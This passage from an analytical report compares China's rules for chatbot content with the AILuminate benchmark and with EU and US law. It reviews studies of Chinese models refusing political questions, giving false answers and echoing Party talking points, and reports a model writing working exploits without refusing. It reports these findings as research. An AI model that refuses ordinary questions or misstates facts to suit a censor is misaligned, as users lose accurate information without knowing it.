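The closest published cases date from June 2026, when regulators penalised several accounts for AI-made false information about the armed forces. They objected partly because it had damaged the military's image, according to Jiang (2026), in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information*. This objection is close to the item on national security and the national image, but the accounts had also spread falsehoods, so the cases look much like the other fakery cases.

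One possible explanation is that prevention works, so filed chatbots produce very little that the CAC would need to punish. Political questions feature heavily in the tests before launch, and Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) argues that developers increasingly build political requirements into the AI systems themselves.

This explanation is plausible for the big chatbots but doesn't cover every case. The Jiangsu relay sites had skipped the assessment, and Alien Chat ran on a foreign model with its safeguards disabled. Such services could presumably generate text about Tiananmen as readily as about sex. Preventive controls in Chinese chatbots also can't stop someone from writing a political post with a foreign model and publishing it on Weibo.

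Regulators also correct some failures privately. These may include political failures, but it is not known how many. In the CAC's account of the second phase, officials in Guangdong dealt one to one with several apps that had broken the rules, and those in Zhejiang gave major platforms individual compliance advice. The CAC did not name the apps. Under Article 14, providers report illegal output directly to the authorities, which creates another private channel.

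The third explanation is that the CAC publicises cases selectively. It described the September cases as a selection of typical ones, published as a warning. Fake disasters and pornographic chatbots make good warnings because most readers will agree that they should be stopped. A notice about a chatbot that criticised the Party would draw attention to the criticism, and readers might learn from it how to get the same answer.

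The evidence for private correction and selective publicity is more direct, because the CAC itself describes both practices. Prevention probably matters a great deal for filed services, but the published cases would look much the same whether it worked well or badly. A breakdown by risk type of the 11.6 million removals in 2026 would help show how much political content regulators find.

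## Comparison with Western content safety, and what is measured in models' answers

Testers outside China also judge chatbots against lists of bad answers. One prominent list, of 12 hazards, is part of AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Its working group includes people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many universities. The tests now cover English, French and Chinese, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

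### Two lists of hazards

| AILuminate hazard | Closest of China's 31 risks |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes, including terrorism | Terrorism or extremism; violence |
| Hate | Ethnic hatred; the nine on discrimination |
| Sexual content | Obscenity or pornography |
| Sex-related crimes | Obscenity or pornography; other illegal content |
| Child sexual exploitation | Obscenity or pornography; other illegal content |
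| Privacy | Privacy; personal information |
| Defamation | Reputation; honour |
| Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Suicide and self-harm | Another person's physical or mental health |
| Specialised advice | The two on accuracy |
| Indiscriminate weapons | None by name |
| Nonviolent crimes, including fraud and hacking | None by name |

None of AILuminate's 12 hazards corresponds to the Chinese categories of subversion, separatism or harm to the national image. A leaflet urging readers to storm a ministry would fail under both lists, since AILuminate's covers encouragement of violence. A leaflet calling for peaceful multi-party elections in China fits none of the AILuminate hazards, but a Chinese reviewer would very probably mark it as subversion.

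Compared with Western content safety, the main gaps in China's requirements are weapons and cyberattacks. TC260's 2025 appendices do not require providers to write any test questions about nerve gas, whereas AILuminate's official test has 1,000 prompts on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.

Even where the headings match, the same answer can pass under one list and fail under the other. AILuminate's reviewers check medical advice only for a disclaimer, not for accuracy, so they would pass a wrong dose with a warning to consult a doctor and fail a correct dose without one. For a medical service in China, the wrong dose would fail and the correct one would pass. AILuminate also allows chatbot answers that demean people for their profession, whereas discrimination by occupation is one of China's 31 risks.

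Ghosh and colleagues give reviewers much more guidance than Appendix A does. For most crimes, an answer may describe the act but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. The chatbot may write dialogue for fictional characters that it may not say itself, and reviewers tend to treat truly ambiguous answers as benign. The essay on local government debt would easily pass under this guidance.

MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts for its AILuminate benchmark secret. It grades each hazard separately, so a total failure on one subject shows up in the results, whereas under the Chinese pass mark a good average could hide it. But AILuminate has no legal force, so a grade of "Poor", the lowest, doesn't stop a company from releasing its chatbot.

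### Who defines harm, and who can object

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines illegal content | Legislature and State Council in broad terms; CAC and TC260 in detail | EU and national legislatures | Congress, states and courts, within the First Amendment |
| Approval before a public chatbot launches | Yes, if it can shape public opinion | No general requirement | No general requirement |
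| Review by a court | Of individual decisions, but not of the Interim Measures themselves | Of decisions and of the rules | Of decisions and of the rules |

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, instead of providing a list like Appendix A. Holocaust denial, for example, counts as illegal content in Germany because it is a crime under German law. Legislators wrote the Act for platforms that carry other people's posts, so it is less clear how far it applies to a chatbot's own answers.

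The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates chatbots directly, but for most of them it mainly requires transparency. Providers must tell people they are talking to a machine and mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, much like China's embedded labels. Developers of the most capable models must also assess "systemic" risks. The accompanying code of practice lists four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control, none of which Appendix A lists, and harmful manipulation.

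In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from banning most speech because of its viewpoint. There are narrow exceptions for speech such as true threats, obscenity and incitement to *imminent* lawless action. Congress could not ban text for harming the national image, but it can target specific harms. In 2025, it made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI.

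How the First Amendment applies to a chatbot is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Section 230 protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, but it may not cover text that a company's own model writes. If it doesn't, American companies could be held responsible for their chatbots' output much as Chinese providers are under Article 9, though through private lawsuits rather than by a content regulator.

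A Chinese company can sue over an individual decision, such as a fine, under the Administrative Litigation Law, but the courts cannot strike down a departmental rule like the Interim Measures. If a company sued over a refused filing, the judge would have very little basis for testing the CAC's decision against a standard as vague as "harming the national image". A company that needs the CAC's approval for its next model also has a reason not to sue.

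#### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government tries to shape the political output of the models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 set two principles for large language models (LLMs). Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour "ideological dogmas", and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), requires federal agencies to write both principles into new LLM contracts.

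The memo was in force in May 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) explained how it applied to the department's own purchases. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a broader contract clause. The law firm McGuireWoods described it in early 2026 as a draft that would go into all of the agency's AI contracts if adopted.

"Neutrality" is about as vague as some of the 31 risks, and the order's own example is not very neutral. A company that sells one model to everyone may also adjust it for all its customers to keep the government's business. But a developer can turn down federal work and offer the public whatever chatbot it likes, an option that a Chinese developer whose service needs filing does not have at home.

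### Political questions put to the models

In the most detailed recent comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on Chinese social media. They asked most models each question 100 times, in Chinese and English, but asked Ernie Bot only in Chinese.

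| Model | Refusals, questions in Chinese |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

These rates don't show that anyone broke the Chinese cap on needless refusals, because few providers would put questions about dissidents in their own question banks. Pan and Xu chose subjects that the government had censored, so 36% isn't the share of all political questions that DeepSeek refuses.

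The Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, with rates from about 8% to 22% (DeepSeek), compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap in accuracy is less certain than the gap in refusals because the ranges overlap and the scoring method matched human judgments only 83% of the time. But false answers may do more damage than refusals, since a reader who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing.

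The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how often models agree with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models had echoed four times as many of them as American models did. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed them in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

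In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so the rise from 12% to 26% is not reliable evidence of a trend.

CAISI has a stake in the results. The commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates", and the tests cover only one government's talking points. These are reasons for others to check the questions, but they don't explain why the same model scores so differently in Chinese and English.

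#### Regulation or training data

A model could avoid discussing Liu Xiaobo because its developer trained it to, or because the Chinese web pages it learned from rarely mention him. Pan and Xu offer three pieces of evidence that training data is not the whole explanation.

- Chinese models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.
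- On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably.
- ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less often than the other three.

The comparison on less sensitive questions is good evidence against general technical weakness, but it is little evidence for or against censored data, which would also have gaps on sensitive subjects. ChatGLM is a single model, and its academic origins might explain its openness just as well. On language, Kimi's scores point in the opposite direction from Pan and Xu's result, but both findings could be right because the two tests measured different things in different models.

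The refusals are probably the best evidence of deliberate control, because a model usually has to be taught to apologize and change the subject. Pan and Xu's method also counted short answers such as "I don't know" as refusals, so a few may reflect real ignorance. False answers are much harder to attribute, because a model that knows little about a subject tends to guess.

American models show some of the same effects without having to satisfy the CAC, so training data clearly also matters. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media gets into training data and can influence answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

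Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the differences. A stronger test would compare a model just before and just after its developer prepared it for filing, but only the developers and perhaps the CAC could run it. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu drew up the questions in June of that year. CAISI's later reports on two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, include no score for political content.

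### Public order, censorship and catastrophic risk

Chinese officials treat content as a matter of state security. Xi Jinping's 2014 doctrine makes political security the foundation of national security, so under it a chatbot that spreads separatism is the same kind of threat as a saboteur. There is a reasonable case for controlling chatbot content even if one rejects that doctrine. Every country bans some speech, and Germany and the United States draw the line in very different places. A popular chatbot can also repeat a false rumour to millions of people in private, where nobody else can correct it. China has published its list of content risks and told companies not to refuse ordinary questions, which is more open than giving them instructions privately by phone.

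This argument works well for pornography, fraud or false reports of a flood, but much less well for criticism of the government, because the state being criticised also decides what counts as harm. A German who thinks the law on Holocaust denial goes too far can say so in print, campaign to repeal it and challenge a conviction in court, whereas a chatbot in China that argued for repealing the rule on subversion might well violate that rule.

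Critics call the political part of the category censorship. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, objects that China's proposals for global AI governance make no commitment to free expression or access to information, and that Chinese models carry the state's controls abroad. The testing rules give the second objection some support, because the 90% pass mark applies to a model's raw output. A developer therefore has to train compliance into the model itself, and anyone who downloads the model gets that training too. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Europeans could then encounter that line in a chatbot without knowing where the model came from, because the AI Act's labels show that the chatbot is a machine but don't give the model's origin.

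Pan and Xu add that this kind of censorship is hard to notice. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao. Someone who asks about Tiananmen to test a chatbot loses nothing if it refuses to answer, but a student who has never heard of Tiananmen may not realise that information is missing.

Defenders can answer that Western models do this too. Fortune reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech. That complaint about the companies is fair, but no American regulator required the refusals, and users can complain about them openly. The argument about exports does need qualifying, because Kimi's scores suggest that the effect abroad may fall mostly on people who use Chinese,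 including the diaspora, and much less on those who ask in English or Spanish.

Another dispute is whether this testing crowds out work on catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer's judgement that political content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules suggests that it might. A company has limited safety staff and will naturally put them on whatever could block its filing. Every provider must write test questions on region and occupation, but none has to test whether its model would help with a pathogen. Sheehan and Singer also think China's system for evaluating the most serious risks lags behind the American one.

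The opposing view is that China has already built a system other governments lack, with a regulator that tests models before launch, many trained assessors and the power to keep a product off the market. TC260 could extend this system to weapons by adding a line to the first group in Appendix A, and every provider that followed the standard would then have to test its model on the subject. There are signs that China is moving in this direction. Sheehan and Singer quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who counted the discussion of extreme risks among the most important changes in version 2.0 of the Framework. They also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would.

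The existing tests may not help much, though. A reviewer trained to spot subversion can't tell whether a protocol for growing a virus would work, and a bank of single questions does not measure what an agent can do over several hours. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives an example of the category growing in a different direction. CAICT, a state research institute, and Ant Group found sensitive material in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning and called it a "new type of content security risk". CAICT has also assessed coding models, so its testing is not limited to politics.

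CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) provides the best direct evidence on dangerous capabilities. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, helped draft TC260's 2024 document. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

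This is consistent with crowding out but is far from proving it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloadable weights, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its own service, while the American models ran with their developers' filters on. Z.ai also had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, and a company of that size might have done little biology testing even if the CAC had never tested its models with political questions.
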